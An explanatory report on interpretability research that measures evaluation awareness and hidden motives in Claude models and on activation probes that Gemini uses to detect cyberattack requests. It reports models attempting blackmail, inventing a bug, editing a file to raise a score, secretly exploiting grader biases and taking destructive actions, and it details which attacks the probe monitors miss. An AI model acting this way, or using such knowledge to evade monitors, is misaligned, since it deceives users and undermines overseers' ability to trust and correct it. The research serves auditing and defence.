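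The researchers used a rough threshold of 5%, which Opus 4.6 exceeded on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, its output expressed no suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual rates. The method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being in a test. It flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

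In some of these cases, the model may have recognised a type of problem rather than a test. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader counted a description as showing awareness of a test if it mentioned that the text was consistent with the benchmark's format. A model that has read about a benchmark could represent the benchmark's name without representing that anyone is now testing it.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions, apparently because the descriptions covered only 50 of the thousands of tokens in a response. Even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

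### Three ways to change the model's suspicion

Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. One check compared evaluations with ordinary use, and the measured rates of suspicion were generally higher on evaluations.

In another experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on a matched prompt that didn't, and used it to steer the model at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting the difference lowered it. The increase is weak evidence, because the verbalizer may have just described the vector the researchers had added. The decrease is more informative, because it suggests that the descriptions had been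 picking up something already present.

They also had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. This is the most natural of the three checks because it changes only the model's input.

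These results support using the measure to compare evaluations or versions of a prompt. But a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would give a higher rate.

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take much less work. But the question might prompt it to combine clues it had not combined before, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to add inferences because it receives only one activation. But its descriptions contain false details, which is a reason to doubt how far this holds.

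### What the Jacobian lens adds

Gurnee and colleagues measured evaluation awareness with a simple score. They took the average log-probability that the Jacobian lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with descriptions from natural language autoencoders at the start of Claude's turns in audit transcripts. A position whose description indicated evaluation awareness scored higher than one whose description did not 85% of the time.

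The score also changed as expected in the three checks. It rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations, and the realistic rewrites lowered it on all 11, with eight of the drops statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher on average than internal coding sessions, and ten scored higher than ordinary conversations. The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the awareness. Both could still respond to text that merely seems artificial, and "fictional" may also appear when a user discusses a novel.

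Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affects behaviour by intervening on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a version of the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens before the model had written anything. "Leverage" appeared as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read about the shutdown. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to artificiality and testing, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

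| Outcome | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentions a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

So the good behaviour depended partly on these representations, but most of it remained after the edit. The edited model still declined in 93% of runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Because the comparison is with an unedited model, it doesn't separate the loss of awareness from general damage to the model's reasoning. Comparing against a model with the same number of unrelated words removed would help separate the two.

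Anthropic found a smaller effect in its audit of Opus 4.6. Inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be less careful in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would consider this with real users too.

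### Audits where the answer is known

When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, "panic" and "fake" appeared on the lens before its text mentioned any deception. When it edited a file to improve a performance score, "manipulation" appeared. Researchers chose these examples after seeing the behaviour, so the readings don't show how often the same words appear during honest work.

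Models with deliberately planted faults allow a fairer test. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's replies, but almost never showed them for a normal model. However, these words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating through reinforcement learning. They may therefore partly reflect what the model has read, and a monitor that treated them as proof of intent could be wrong.

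Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could uncover a planted motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study, that the models scoring its answers have 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit many of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An audit counted as a success if the auditor discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

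Reading activations gives auditors a real but limited advantage. Auditors who could search the invented documents did well without it, and the results depended on which layer was read. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the shared motive. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

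The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn its description of the invented study from its own weights instead of from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it weakens the result as evidence about what a particular activation contains.

### Directions for traits and emotions

Generating descriptions for every token takes too much compute for monitoring, but measuring an activation along a fixed direction takes almost none. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) identifies such directions for traits including malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. Each direction is the model's average activation when instructions make it show the trait, minus its average activation when instructions make it avoid the trait.

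The model's activation along this direction at the end of a prompt helps predict how strongly the reply will show the trait. Adding the direction to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and shifts along it during fine-tuning correlate with changes in the model's character. The experiments used small open models. Much of the predictive success came from distinguishing prompts that openly encourage a trait from prompts that discourage it, which is easier than detecting a subtle change in a deployed product.

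A direction's label can also be a poor guide to its effects. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes emotion vectors that Anthropic derived from stories about characters feeling each emotion. Steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with negative ones reduced them. Monitoring only for signs of distress would have missed the increase.

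### Probes as monitors in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into its public products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers developed them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People can label such requests, so the researchers could measure the probes' errors directly, which is impossible for evaluation awareness. The request is also visible in the text, so the advantage of a probe is its lower cost. The model has already computed the activations, and reading them costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check the prompt.

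The main difficulty was a change in prompt length. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request whose 100 tokens score 5 each, and the rest score 0. The average is about 0.0006, too low to reveal the request. Taking the single highest score avoids this but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

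Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. For one of its ten attention heads, with token scores $v_j$ and learned weights $\alpha_j$, this is

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_jv_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

The table compares it with the averaging probe, with an attention probe that weights tokens across the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. The probes in the table were trained without long prompts.

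| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
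| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe almost solved the problem of length. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. The window probe still missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so design alone can't prepare a probe for every change in its inputs.

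Even a low false-alarm rate matters at this scale. If one ordinary request in 10,000 were an attack, a probe that flags 0.7% of harmless requests would raise about 70 false alarms for each attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe alone for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. All these figures come from test sets, some of them synthetic, not from live traffic.

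### What the readings contribute to system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its abilities and risks. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools it had tried in its alignment assessment. For Mythos Preview, it also monitored training. According to *Section 4b* of the third-party summary, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for features related to deception, cheating, distress and evaluation awareness.

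The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Based on interpretability work that included reading the model's activations, Anthropic concluded that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The card also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders, which the model did not always state in its output.

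The overall risk ratings in the autumn cards depend more visibly on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low" and referred to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). That report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.
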